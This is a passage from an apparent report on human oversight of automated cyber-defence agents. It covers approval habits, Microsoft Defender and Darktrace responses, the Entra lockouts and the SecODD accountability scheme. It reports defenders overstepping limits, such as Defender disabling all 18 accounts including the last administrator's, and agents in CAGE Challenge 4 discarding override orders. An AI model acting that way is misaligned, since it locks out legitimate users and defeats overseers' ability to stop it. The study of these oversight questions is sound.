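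*Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) tested whether extra information about the attacker helps human defenders. Eighty people employed in software and IT services, recruited online, played 40 rounds against a learning attacker and chose one of six parts of a cloud system to protect in each round. Half also saw estimated probabilities for how the attack would develop, but this did not reliably improve protection overall. In the last ten rounds, when the attacker had largely stopped experimenting, the group with forecasts protected 1.5 percentage points more of the data, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.29). With 40 people per group, the study could reliably detect only fairly large effects. Participants also chose which of the two games to join instead of being randomly assigned.

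Participants were also more likely to protect the same part again after a success than after a failure, a pattern that the automated defenders did not show. An approver may similarly agree to an isolation more readily because the last one worked.

*Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*, by Blakely, Billings and colleagues, describes an experiment at a 2022 NATO exercise in Estonia. Six teams had competing objectives, including monitoring a simulated power grid, and three of them, picked at random, had a prototype autonomous defender to help them. Even if those three teams had all beaten the other three, it would be weak evidence that the agent helped, because that would happen in one of every 20 random draws if the agent made no difference.

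None of these experiments varies the readability of the actions. A direct test could show two groups the same alerts and proposals, with the action labeled "Disrupt" for one group and "Restart: ends all user sessions" for the other, and compare how often each group refuses the harmful proposals.

### Why people approve what they have not checked

*ContextBuddy* (2025), which presents an assistant for investigating alerts, summarises a dilemma from earlier research. Recommendations with explanations speed up decisions but can lead people to accept wrong recommendations (over-reliance). Delaying the recommendation until people have thought for themselves reduces this, but can lead them to reject correct ones (under-reliance), especially if they are experienced analysts who distrust AI. In *ContextBuddy*'s own user study, analysts receive evidence for and against each type of intrusion but no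 recommendation. That suits a diagnosis, but an approval request is itself a recommendation because it proposes an action.

Explanations are not a reliable fix. Aref and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and others in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer but did not make the combined decisions more accurate than either party's alone. In a 2025 study by Nguyen and others, which they also cite, showing the AI's confidence helped when it was well calibrated and hurt otherwise. Displaying an ETS would carry the same risk if its threshold came from laboratory records and the network behaved differently.

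Approval can also become a habit because it is usually right. Suppose 95 of every 100 proposals are sound. Someone who approves everything unread makes the right decision 95 times. A careful colleague who catches four of the five bad proposals but wrongly refuses four good ones is also right 95 times, and takes far longer. The colleague has prevented four harmful actions, perhaps including one that would have led to the loss of an important server, but a manager who measures speed and accuracy would see only that the colleague was slower.

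A plain name can strengthen the habit of approving actions without checking the evidence. "Isolate, PublicWeb1" takes a second to read, and a reader who understands it may feel that the check is complete without having looked at the alerts. The cyber range tests showed that people can be good at judging alerts, but the participants chose responses themselves from the evidence and had no proposal to accept.

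Designers can make analysts more likely to check actions by asking for approval less often. Zhang and colleagues suggest merging repeated disagreements about the same suspected cause into one case and setting a "fatigue budget", a limit on how many referrals each analyst receives in a given period. Lower-risk referrals beyond the limit would wait for a later batch, while the most serious would still reach the analyst immediately. Rajhans recommends recording which explanations an analyst opened before approving an action. This would reveal approvals given without looking at the evidence, though opening an explanation doesn't prove that the analyst read it.

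### Attacks that move faster than the approval queue

One objection to an approval step is that it gives the intruder time. *Toward Human Digital Twins for Cybersecurity Simulations on the Metaverse* attributes a version of this objection to Booker and Musman, who concluded that defence needs autonomous agents aligned with the defenders' preferences.

The threat has since become more pressing. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's warning that AI makes attackers faster and more persistent, lets them work at larger scale and lowers their costs. Many combine software built for authorised security testing with cheap and capable AI models. The objection has a limit, however, because none of the weaknesses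 these attackers exploit is new, as the title of the NCSC's post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, indicates. An organisation that fixes them in advance will have fewer urgent decisions to make.

Some of the pressure for faster responses comes from vendors. Darktrace, which sells autonomous response software, says that detection and containment at machine speed are critical. An approval queue can't move that fast. The company also warns that excessive automation and misplaced trust become security risks themselves.

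However, David Chismon argues in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026) that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can. Chismon quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker who crashes a server by mistake loses a target, but a defender who does so has to explain to colleagues why their work was interrupted.

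The choice depends on the action as well as on the attacker's speed. Let p be the probability that the intrusion is real and C the harm of acting by mistake, as before. Let q be the share of mistaken actions that the approver stops, g the extra damage an intruder does per minute of delay, and w the wait in minutes. Leaving aside sound actions that the approver wrongly refuses, asking is worthwhile when

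(1 − p) × q × C > p × g × w

Suppose p is 0.5, q is 0.8, g is 0.5 and the queue takes ten minutes, so the right-hand side, the expected harm from waiting, is 2.5. Isolating an ordinary laptop by mistake does harm of 1, and asking prevents an expected 0.4 of that, which is too little to justify the wait. Reinstalling a payroll server by mistake does harm of 20, and asking prevents an expected 8, which justifies it. If the intruder does damage five times as fast, the harm from waiting rises to 12.5 and asking is no longer justified even for the server. Asking is also unjustified for the server at the original rate of damage if habit reduces q to 0.2, because the approver then prevents an expected harm of only 2. An approver who rarely reads the requests therefore strengthens the speed objection.

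### Alternatives to approving each action

An organisation can approve some types of action in advance. For example, it might let the defender isolate laptops at any time but require a person's consent to reinstall a server. *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration for Augmented Cybersecurity Operations* supports this kind of division. It sorts 29 functions of a security operations centre by the thinking, attention and coordination they require, and matches them to four AI agent roles that differ in autonomy. It also adds a new function for overseeing those agents.

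Advance approval works only if the defender's actions are separate and well defined, as the first section explained. It can give people more time for the other decisions. If the defender may block a suspicious connection immediately, the intruder does damage more slowly while a person decides whether to reinstall the server. But people give this approval before they know the circumstances. Isolating one laptop causes little disruption, but isolating 50 in an hour closes the office, so advance approval also needs limits on the number and scope of actions, which a later section discusses.

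As a compromise, the defender can announce an action and carry it out after a short veto window, say 30 seconds, unless someone objects. If nobody responds, the action goes ahead, whereas an unanswered approval request would leave the intruder in place. *Teammates Instead of Tools* compares consent and veto in a target-detection task where one person monitors four software agents. Under consent, an agent's decision takes effect if the person approves it. Under veto, the agent acts and the person can change the result afterwards, which works for a label on a map but not for an erased disk.

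Even a short veto window is long compared with some response times. In the *PocketAgents* tests, adding 30 seconds would have more than doubled the fastest response time. A window also helps only if someone is watching. If one analyst is handling several incidents at three in the morning, a veto may differ little from full automation.

Reviewing actions afterwards doesn't delay the response to an attack. A reviewer can read the alerts without a deadline and see what happened after the action, which an approver can't. Reviewers can also check a sample instead of every action. If they check 60 randomly chosen isolations and find no mistake, they can be about 95 percent confident that the defender's error rate for isolations is below 5 percent. But by then the laptop's user has already lost an hour of work, and if the action erased a server's only copy of its data, the review comes too late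 to prevent the loss. Review therefore suits actions with a tested rollback, while destructive actions still need a person's approval beforehand.

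## Automated response in commercial products

Many companies already let software respond to intrusions without human approval, but this software differs from the defenders that researchers train in simulators. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production that learned its response policy by reinforcement learning. Production systems rely on playbooks that isolate or reinstall a machine when a known sign of attack appears. In most of the commercial products described here, trained models detect attacks, and the software then takes one of a few actions that engineers have defined.

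### Microsoft Defender's actions

Microsoft Defender XDR is a security suite that collects signals from a customer's computers, user accounts, email and cloud applications. Its automatic attack disruption feature combines related signals into one incident, identifies the devices and accounts the attacker is using, and restricts them while the attack is still in progress. Microsoft documents four main actions:

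| Action | What enforces it | Effect | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain device | The customer's other devices that run Defender | They block traffic to and from the suspect device | An operator releases the device |
| Isolate device (preview) | Defender's software on the suspect device | Blocks most of its traffic, except to security services | After a set time, or when an operator releases it |
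| Contain user | Devices that run Defender | They restrict the account's sign-ins, file access and connections | An operator releases the user |
| Disable user | The domain controller (the server that manages accounts) or Microsoft's cloud identity service | Suspends the account itself | An operator enables the account |

Defender's "contain" and "isolate" actions work in opposite ways, although the words are near synonyms in English. trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* explains that containment works even against a device without Defender's software, because neighbouring devices block it. A contained laptop may therefore still reach any machine that Defender doesn't protect. Isolation needs the software on the suspect device, and iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* describes it as a feature for end-user workstations.

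The two account actions also differ more than their names suggest. Containing a user leaves the account enabled, so services outside the protected devices may still accept sign-ins by its owner or the intruder. "Disable user" blocks those sign-ins, but it locks out the owner as well as the intruder. If the customer synchronises accounts between its own servers and Microsoft's cloud, Defender disables the account in both places.

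### Triggers and exclusions

Defender uses several kinds of trained model, including neural networks, decision trees and small language models, to decide when to act. Microsoft puts the confidence level for containment at 99 percent or higher and defines confidence as precision, so at least 99 of every 100 detections that lead to containment should be real attacks. The company calculates precision from its own production data and tests new detectors in audit mode before releasing them widely.

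The figure doesn't show how many attacks Defender misses. It also covers only part of the first section's condition for acting, p × L > C. High precision means that p, the probability of a real intrusion, is high, but the harm C depends on whose accounts Defender disables and how many it disables at once.

A related capability, predictive shielding, acts on less direct evidence. Microsoft explains that when Defender detects signs of credential theft on a device, it can preemptively restrict accounts whose passwords the thief may have obtained. It may therefore restrict some people whose accounts no intruder has touched.

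Customers can exempt particular users, device groups or network addresses. They can also choose an automation level for each device group, according to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*. The description of one level, "Semi - require approval for all folders", states that all remediation actions require approval. But according to Microsoft's configuration guide, attack disruption can still act without approval at the Semi level, so choosing that level does not ensure that a person stays in charge of containment.

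To exempt a device group from automatic containment, an administrator has to select "No automated response", which also stops Defender's other automated investigations for that group. Customers who want to turn off attack disruption altogether must open a support case, and Microsoft advises against both options.

### The action record and the undo function

Defender marks a disrupted incident with a tag and a yellow banner, and lists its actions in an "Action center". Microsoft notes that the Action center shows past actions but not their current status. A newer column, still in preview, shows whether each action is active or inactive. None of the five statuses proposed earlier for a supervisor's orders shows this, because an isolation can be "completed" and then expire an hour later.

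The DeviceEvents table is easier to misread. According to the current version of the Microsoft page, it records the blocks that result from containment, not the containment itself. If Defender contains a user who then makes no attempt to connect, the table may not show it. An earlier version of the page told analysts to look for containment actions there. Another table, DisruptionAndResponseEvents, lists the automatic actions across the whole organisation.

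The "AttackDisruption" filter also returns predictive shielding actions, so an analyst can't tell from that label whether Defender detected an account taking part in an attack or only flagged its password as possibly stolen. When Defender disables an account on a customer's own servers, it acts by default through the domain controller's built-in system account, so the directory's log lists the domain controller as the source.

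In spring 2025, security analysts mistook an automated response for an attack. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes the incident, citing a paper by Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. Within minutes of an employee entering a password on a fraudulent website, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The response worked, but the analysts took the spreading restrictions for an intruder moving through the network and escalated the case to the organisation's security leadership before they found the cause.

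To undo an action, an operator selects the device or account and chooses to release or enable it. Microsoft says security teams can reverse every automatic action. It also warns that a script that keeps every current employee's account enabled could accidentally reactivate an account that Defender has just disabled.

### Two outside tests of Defender

In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) ran 20 automated attacks on a test network of eight machines protected by Defender. Both work for Horizon3.ai, which sells the attack software they used. They wanted to evaluate language-model agents that adjust Defender's settings, but found that Defender's own automatic responses accounted for nearly all the blocks in most tests. They could see what Defender blocked, but not how it reached each decision to contain a user.

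Two attacks on the same network, two days apart and with the same settings, produced 111 and 991 blocks from user containment. Prinos and Brush conclude that Defender's automatic behaviour changed during their study, and new types of block also appeared in the log. But the totals count blocked attempts, so an attacker who kept retrying from one contained account could raise them without any further decision by Defender. Alerts left over from earlier tests may also have contributed, since the researchers found that such alerts raised a machine's risk level and led Defender to intervene in later tests. They cleared this state between runs from the third pair of experiments on.

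In the tests after the first, Defender contained essentially only the account the attack software had started from. It did not contain the other accounts the software used, including administrator accounts. The researchers had switched off Defender's cloud-based protection to keep conditions stable, so a normal installation might do better.

The log was also incomplete. The attack software recorded 15 actions that were stopped after it had delivered its code to the target, but Defender's event table had a matching block for only 13 of them.

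Fixed rules with clear names did not necessarily perform well either. The agents switched on a Defender rule against credential theft. It logged 55 events while the attack software made 370 attempts to steal credentials, and ordinary Windows processes triggered most of the 55. Defender reports such events at most once an hour for each process, so the rule may have fired more often than the log shows.

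Enriquez (2026), in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, found the opposite problem to uncontained accounts. In a test organisation with 18 accounts, Defender responded to simulated hostile activity by disabling all of them, including the local domain administrator's, and nobody could use the domain. An attacker could trigger this response to lock out legitimate users. Each detection may have been correct, since there was hostile activity on the accounts, but disabling the last working administrator account does far more harm than disabling the first.

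Microsoft declined to comment on the paper, but told CSO Online that customers can exclude selected users and reverse automated responses at any time. Someone must still be able to sign in to reverse a response. Excluding an emergency administrator account would help with that, but Defender then wouldn't disable the account if an intruder took it over.

### Darktrace and the "pattern of life"

Darktrace's response software monitors network traffic and learns what is normal for each device. Its product page lists several responses, some with names that define the action more precisely than others.

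Darktrace's "Block matching connections" action stops a suspicious connection and all later ones that fit the same criteria. If it blocks FTP, an old file transfer protocol, the device can't open any outgoing connection to port 21. An operator can work out what the block will stop without knowing anything about Darktrace's models. A full quarantine is just as predictable, since it cuts off all the device's traffic.

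Darktrace's "Enforce pattern of life" action blocks every connection that its model does not currently classify as normal for the device. As the model learns, the same rule permits a different set of connections.

Suppose an accounts server starts sending nightly backups to a new storage company on 3 March. If Darktrace enforces the pattern of life on 4 March, it may block the backup as unfamiliar. A month later, the same action may allow the backup because it has become part of the server's normal pattern. The log would record both actions as "Enforce pattern of life", so an operator who had learned from the first that the action stops backups would be wrong about the second. If an intruder had been copying small amounts of data for weeks, that copying might also have become part of the normal pattern, and the action would not stop it.

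Darktrace can also enforce the pattern of a group of similar devices that the software chooses automatically. To predict the effect, an operator has to know which devices are in the group and what is normal for them. A useful record of the action would therefore include the connections it blocked or a saved copy of what the model considered normal at the time.

The changing definition has a practical advantage because enforcing a pattern of life lets the user's familiar work continue. A quarantine is easier to predict but stops all the user's work. If the model is good, enforcing the pattern instead greatly reduces the harm from a false alarm, and a time limit reduces it further. Darktrace's *Auto-Color Backdoor* describes an intrusion in which the software enforced the pattern on the affected device for 30 minutes.

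The "Automatic" option is the hardest to interpret because its name doesn't specify any action. The software chooses a response based on the details of the alert. For suspicious access to shared files, for example, it may block only the port for file sharing. The option resembles the combined "Clean" action in the first section, whose log entry didn't show whether a host's users had been interrupted. An operator needs to see which response the software selected.

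A clearly named block can also fail to take effect. One customer reports in a PeerSpot review that Darktrace blocks a connection by sending forged reset messages, which tell both ends to close it. The customer says this doesn't work in their shared data centre. A single review is weak evidence about the product in general, but a buyer can test blocking on their own network with a harmless connection. Darktrace can also pass a block to another company's firewall or device software, so the same action may succeed on one part of a network and fail on another.

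Evidence of how well Darktrace's responses work comes mostly from the company and its customers. One American municipality credits the software with responding to 58 percent of its incidents and saving 4,316 hours of work. These figures don't show how many responses were correct or how often they interrupted legitimate work.

### Human confirmation mode

According to IT Brief New Zealand, Darktrace's human confirmation mode shows the action the system would take and waits for a person to approve it. Darktrace says many customers start in this mode and switch to full autonomy within weeks. During that time, a team can compare the proposed actions with its own judgement. But the label "Enforce pattern of life" is a poor basis for approving an action unless the screen also shows which connections the action would block.

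Darktrace's *To Be XOR Not to Be* gives an example of the speed objection to approval. A customer had Darktrace's software in confirmation mode when XorDDoS, malware that uses infected machines to attack other networks, reached the customer's network in the early hours of the morning. Probably nobody was at work to approve a response, and the infection succeeded. Darktrace says autonomous mode would have prevented it entirely, which is plausible, but Darktrace sells that mode. Customers can restrict autonomous response to certain hours, devices or events, so a team could approve actions during the day and let the software act alone at night.

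### An agent trained on analysts' decisions

Blackpoint Cyber's security agent for Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts, from July 2026, has a more conventional list of actions but a learned rule for using them. It can suspend an account, force a password reset or end active sessions. The company says the agent contains attacks in under two minutes on average and in as little as 21 seconds (Blackpoint Cyber, 2026). According to IT Brief Australia, the agent also records its reasoning and refers cases below its confidence threshold to human analysts.

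Blackpoint trained the agent on years of its analysts' decisions and on evidence from hundreds of breaches. The agent is closer to a learned response policy than Defender's fixed responses are, but it learns from people's past choices instead of by trial and error for a reward. Blackpoint calls it an AI agent, but that term doesn't establish whether a language model makes the decisions. The recorded reasoning, like the written reasons discussed earlier, may not be what led to the action.

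The agent also keeps retraining on analysts' decisions. "Suspend account" always means the same thing, unlike "Enforce pattern of life", but the evidence that triggers it can change. If analysts become quicker to suspend accounts after a serious breach, the agent may learn to do the same, even though the customer hasn't changed any settings.

### The Entra lockouts of April 2025

In April 2025, administrators at many organisations found that Microsoft's cloud identity service, Entra ID, had blocked some of their users. The incident shows how hard an automated action can be to diagnose even when it is named in the log. It is not evidence about the quality of learned defenders, because neither Microsoft's explanation nor the reporting indicates that a learned component was involved.

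In Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), an administrator describes being unable to sign in to Teams on 19 April. The sign-in log showed that the service had blocked the account as a risk. The audit log showed that at 05:01 UTC a component called "MACE Credential Revocation" had changed the date from which the account's refresh tokens were valid. A refresh token lets an application stay signed in without asking for the password again, so moving this date forward forces the user to sign in again. Another page listed the reason for the risk rating as "leaked credentials".

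The administrator had never heard of MACE (Microsoft Account Compromise Exchange), which distributes notices of leaked credentials. The audit trail showed that an internal Microsoft process had added it to the organisation's account at 05:00:42, less than two minutes before it acted. Microsoft's service health dashboard showed no problem with Entra ID. The best clue was that other administrators reported the same lockouts at the same time. Many unrelated organisations were unlikely to have leaked passwords within the same few hours, so the fault was probably Microsoft's.

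Microsoft gave customers a different cause from the one in the logs. On 18 April it had discovered that it was storing some users' refresh tokens in its internal logs, rather than only information about them. It invalidated those tokens as a precaution, which "inadvertently generated alerts" that the users' credentials might have leaked. Microsoft said it had no indication of unauthorised access to the tokens.

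The effects of the token invalidation and the false alerts were therefore easy to confuse. Invalidating a token would only have made a user sign in again, but the false alert marked the user as a risk, which blocked the sign-in. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that support staff gave one customer an error code for an access policy and told another that the problem was related to an outage. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* attributes the lockouts to the new MACE application. This fits Microsoft's explanation if MACE invalidated the tokens, as seems likely from the audit log.

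Microsoft said the alerts went out on 20 April between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC, but the administrator's log recorded the change on 19 April. The logged time of day falls within Microsoft's window, so Microsoft may have given the wrong date. An investigator who searched the logs only for the stated period would have missed the event.

The administrator suspected a false alarm but reset the password anyway to regain access. BleepingComputer's *Microsoft Entra account lockouts caused by user token logging mishap* reports that Microsoft also told customers they could mark an affected user as safe. This is quicker than a reset, but would have been wrong if the password had leaked. Until Microsoft explained the cause, the reset was the safer option, though organisations with many blocked users would have had to reset each password.

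## Who authorises an action and who answers for it

After the Entra lockouts, customers' administrators had to repair Microsoft's mistake. When a learned defender makes a mistake, even more parties may share the responsibility, including the organisation that switched it on, the supervisor on shift, the company that trained the model, the supplier of the playbook and the cloud provider. To divide responsibility fairly, an investigator has to know what the defender was allowed to do and who could have stopped it.

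In *SecODD*, Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) propose a scheme for deciding this, adapted from the regulation of self-driving vehicles. A self-driving vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself, such as a motorway in dry weather. Kang and colleagues define a similar domain for cyber defenders.

### The permitted set

In SecODD, a defender's authority is a set of permitted combinations:

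ODD_sec ⊆ A × T × D × P

Here A stands for the classes of asset, T for time windows, D for levels of data sensitivity and P for defensive responses. (A and P had other meanings in the first section.) The product A × T × D × P contains every combination of these, and the organisation chooses which ones to permit. Four classes of asset, three time windows, three levels of data sensitivity and six responses would give 216 combinations. An organisation could permit "isolate" for an office laptop at any hour, but for a production server only when a supervisor is on duty.

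Kang and colleagues give this example for a company's security operations centre:

| | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Machines outside live production; test accounts | Access roles in live production; services that customers use |
| Time | Normal supervised operation; approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migration, deployment and change freezes |
| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data; trade secrets |
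| Responses | Observe, alert, slow traffic down, isolate one host | Revoke credentials across the whole organisation; change policies that affect several customers |

Some forbidden entries are conditional. For example, two people can jointly approve isolating a live server. If information about planned changes is missing or out of date, the defender may only recommend containment.

The organisation can also define exceptions. For example, it may temporarily allow the defender to isolate a production machine when there is a serious sign of ransomware and recent proof that the system is in a trusted state. The defender then does not have to wait for two approvers while files are being encrypted, but the exception relies on a detection that may be mistaken.

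### Control states and the chance of an override

At any moment the defender is in one of four control states:

| State | What the defender may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| s₀, Advisory | Propose an action for a person to approve | A playbook waits for an analyst's approval |
| s₁, Reversible automated | Act alone if it can undo the action within a set time | Quarantine a host, with a rollback that takes only minutes |
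| s₂, High-impact automated | Act alone with advance authorisation, followed by a compulsory review | Freeze the account that a critical program uses to sign in |
| s₃, Halt | Nothing beyond a minimum-risk set of functions | An operator has suspended the defender |

The organisation's obligations grow with the defender's authority. A defender that only advises needs ordinary AI governance. One that takes reversible actions also needs a risk assessment, logging, a way to override it, rollback and safety updates. For high-impact actions, Kang and colleagues add formal authorisation, independent validation, financial responsibility and reports to a registry. Operators must be able to halt the defender through at least two independent channels.

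Human oversight enters the scheme as a probability:

P_int(s, t) = Pr[a qualified person overrides the defender within τ_O | s, t]

where s is the control state, t is the time and τ_O is the time allowed for an override. Kang and colleagues would estimate P_int from logs of how quickly staff acknowledge requests, from the availability of the override channels and from confirmation that someone was on call. Suppose analysts stop the defender in time in 40 of 50 unannounced drills. The estimate is then 0.8, although drills held at three in the morning might give a much lower figure.

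An auditor can check such a number more easily than a general assurance that people supervise the system. But these records mostly show whether someone could have responded in time. An approver who answers every request promptly without reading it would make P_int look high. The limit τ_O must also be shorter than the time in which an action does lasting harm, because a five-minute override doesn't help if the defender erases a disk in one minute. An override should count only when it takes effect, since a busy agent may discard the order, as the agents in CAGE Challenge 4 did.

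### Duties, evidence and due care

For each party, SecODD keeps a record of its role, authority, duty and evidence. These are shortened entries for three of them:

| Party | Authority | Duty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying organisation and its supervisor | Halt the defender or suspend its authority | Write and update the permitted set; approve high-impact actions; rehearse overrides and rollback | Versions of the permitted set; acknowledgement logs; records of drills |
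| AI vendor | Issue safety updates; withdraw playbooks | Test the defender within its stated limits; disclose known weaknesses | Model and policy versions; test reports |
| Outside security provider | Hold actions that await approval; trigger a report to the registry | Monitor as agreed; preserve data for the investigation | Escalation logs; service reports |

Recording each person's authority alongside their duties helps prevent unfair blame. For example, a supervisor who had a duty to stop bad actions but no working halt control could not have met it. After an incident, an investigator works out which safeguard failed and who could have prevented or detected the failure. The deploying organisation generally answers for a faulty set of permitted actions or missing logs, and the vendor for an unsafe model or playbook update.

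To show due care, an organisation has to meet seven conditions:

1. It has a written, versioned permitted set and a list of forbidden actions.
2. People authorise high-impact actions in advance and can review them within the time limit.
3. Independent evaluators have tested the defender with simulated attacks and in "shadow mode", where it makes decisions without carrying them out.
4. A tamper-evident log records inputs, model and policy versions, scores, commands and overrides.
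5. The organisation installs safety-critical updates by the vendor's deadline.
6. Staff have several ways to override the defender, and rehearse overrides and rollback on a published schedule.
7. The organisation reports incidents to the competent authority after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

Kang and colleagues call these conditions a "Mitigation Safe Harbor". Unlike most legal safe harbours, their proposal does not include automatic immunity, so an organisation could meet all seven conditions and still lose in court.

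### The accountability formula

A single score combines the permitted set, the chance of an override and the seven conditions:

L = α·[action outside the permitted set] + β·(1 − P_int) + γ·[due-care condition violated]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The weights α, β and γ are zero or positive, and someone has to choose them as a matter of policy. A higher L means that more of the accountability falls on the deploying organisation. With all three weights set to 1, these cases show how the score behaves:

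| Case | P_int | L |
|---|---|---|
| Action outside the set, no condition violated | 0.8 | 1 + 0.2 + 0 = 1.2 |
| Permitted action, no condition violated | 0.8 | 0 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 |
| Permitted action that nobody could have stopped, no condition violated | 0 | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1.0 |
| Permitted action, but nobody had rehearsed the rollback | 0.8 | 0 + 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 |

The score doesn't depend on how much harm an action causes. Isolating a test laptop outside the permitted hours adds as much to L as revoking every employee's credentials without permission. One serious failure among the seven conditions also counts as much as seven. Two incidents that both score 1.2 may therefore have little else in common. Kang and colleagues describe L as "a measurement model, not a damages function". It is most useful to investigators as a checklist of the evidence to examine for each term.

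### A file migration mistaken for ransomware

Kang and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a false alarm. Staff have approved a large file migration, during which a critical application server renames files in bulk. Bulk renaming is typical of ransomware, so a defender that is allowed to take reversible actions isolates the server, ends its sessions and freezes its service principal, the account that a program uses to sign in to other systems. The isolation interrupts a service that customers use.

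The audit has five steps:

1. The auditor identifies the control state, which Kang and colleagues give as s₁, reversible automated action.
2. The auditor compares the action with the permitted set. Nobody had entered the migration window, and the action counts as outside the set.
3. The auditor reviews the evidence on each party. The deploying organisation had not connected its change calendar to the defender. The review also traces part of the gap to the supplier, whose product was sensitive to changes in its data feed, and to the infrastructure provider's delivery of logs.
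4. The auditor checks the seven conditions. The evidence is complete enough, an override was possible in time and the rollback worked.
5. The organisation corrects the fault. From now on the defender may only advise when change information is missing, and it needs two independent signs of ransomware before it contains a machine. Repeated false alarms on the same class of critical asset suspend its authority.

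The paper gives no value of P_int for this incident. If it were 0.95 and the weights were 1, L would be 1.05, and almost all of that would come from the action being outside the permitted set.

That finding is uncertain, because a set with no entry about migrations doesn't obviously exclude an action during one. The finding follows if the organisation has adopted the rule from the earlier example, under which the defender may recommend containment but not carry it out when change information is missing. But that example also included an exception for ransomware. If this false alarm had met that exception's terms, the isolation would have been inside the set and L would have fallen to 0.05, although the customers would have lost the same service.

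The choice of control state is also doubtful. The defender is in s₁ when it freezes a service principal on a critical workload, but Kang and colleagues give that action as their example of a high-impact action, which belongs in s₂. If the freeze counts as high-impact, the organisation needed formal authorisation and a compulsory review, and the audit should have checked for both.

In a second scenario, a defender with too much authority mistakes a burst of failed one-time login codes for an attack on passwords. The codes were valid but failed because a clock had drifted during maintenance. The defender revokes credentials across the organisation, and the case reaches a person only afterwards. Kang and colleagues treat this as a failure of the permitted set and the chance of an override. The late escalation arguably also violates the second due-care condition, so the same failure could raise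 L twice.

In their evaluation, Kang and colleagues assumed the facts of each scenario and derived the pass or fail results from them, without measuring any deployed system. They write that the thresholds and weights need to be calibrated with data from real security operations centres. The scenarios therefore show how an audit could proceed, but not whether two auditors would reach the same result or whether the scheme prevents incidents.

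### Why the audit needs fixed meanings

An auditor has to match a log entry with a response in P to decide whether the action was permitted. Suppose P includes "isolate host" and the log contains "isolate, AppServer2". The match is reliable only if "isolate" has one fixed effect, such as "block all traffic to and from this host, except to the monitoring server, until an operator releases it". In the cyber range tests described earlier, the first version of the traffic block also cut the machine off from monitoring. An organisation that approved isolation on the understanding that alerts would continue had not approved that version, even though it had the same name.

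The false ransomware alarm has the same problem. The defender isolated a host, ended sessions and froze an account, but only isolation appears by name in the example set. An auditor would have to decide whether freezing one account is a small case of "revoke credentials", and whether ending a session is part of isolating a host. Someone could reverse the isolation and reactivate the account, but users whose sessions ended may have lost unsaved work, so the response may not have been fully reversible.

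Kang and colleagues offer a partial solution. They require each playbook to state its preconditions, expected result, required privileges and order of recovery. They also require the log to link every command to the versions of the model, prompt, policy and playbook behind it. If a supplier changes what "isolate" does in version 4, an auditor can still look up the definition that applied when a command was issued.

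For an action such as Darktrace's "Enforce pattern of life", the auditor would need a record of what the software blocked as well as the version numbers, because the action's effect can change while the playbook and the permitted set stay the same.

Fixed meanings also don't limit how many permitted actions a defender takes. The permitted set applies to one combination at a time, so a lockout of every account, like the one in Enriquez's test, could consist entirely of permitted actions. Kang and colleagues identify the lack of a "blast-radius cap" (a limit on how much one decision can affect) as a fault in the login scenario, but their definition of the permitted set has no term for such a cap. An organisation could add limits such as a maximum of five isolations an hour, or a rule that a person must approve any action on the last working administrator account.

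### The Security Autonomy Matrix

An organisation that finds SecODD too elaborate could start with a simple table. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) suggests one row for each security task in which an AI agent's mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse. It cites a 2026 SANS Institute survey in which 41 percent of organisations used generative AI for security under a strict policy and 39 percent used it informally without one. Without a written record of an agent's authority, a team has to piece it together from tool settings and people's memories.

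In a summary for SANS, Zeltser grants authority by type of action (read, write, send, spend or delete) and lists five levels of autonomy. At "Manual" a person does all the work, and at "Advisory" the AI only recommends. At "Supervised" it acts after a person approves, at "Conditional" it acts alone within set limits, and at "Independent" it acts alone and a person audits the results. One agent can have different levels for different actions, so an agent that removes phishing emails might read mailboxes independently but need approval for each deletion.

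A row for a defender that contains infected laptops might contain these decisions:

| Column | Decision |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Read alerts: Independent. Isolate a laptop: Conditional, at most five an hour. Reinstall a laptop: Supervised |
| Accountable person | The head of the security operations centre |
| Gate | An analyst approves each reinstallation and can release any isolated laptop |
| Residual risk | A false alarm interrupts someone's work; the hourly limit keeps this from spreading |
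| Reevaluation trigger | Two wrong isolations in a quarter, or a new model version; expires on 30 June 2027 |

The expiry date has no counterpart among SecODD's seven conditions. It requires the organisation to decide again even if nothing has gone wrong. Zeltser also treats a significant change to the model as a reason to reconsider, because the agent earned its autonomy under the previous version. This rule is harder to apply to a product such as Blackpoint's, which keeps retraining on analysts' decisions. The organisation would have to define how much change is significant, or test the agent at regular intervals.

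Zeltser's types of action are broad for network defence. Isolating a laptop and changing a firewall for the whole company are both "write" actions, and reinstalling a server involves writing and deleting. A security team would need to name separate actions within a type, as the example row does. Zeltser's advice to make actions reversible also applies to network defence. The phishing agent can move messages to a recoverable quarantine instead of deleting them, so it needs less supervision.

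Zeltser names one person who answers for the AI's actions, so everyone knows whom to ask, but that person may be unable to correct a fault in the vendor's model. SecODD's records for each party are better suited to an investigation that involves several companies. An organisation could use both by naming an owner for each row and recording what suppliers must provide.

### What the EU AI Act requires

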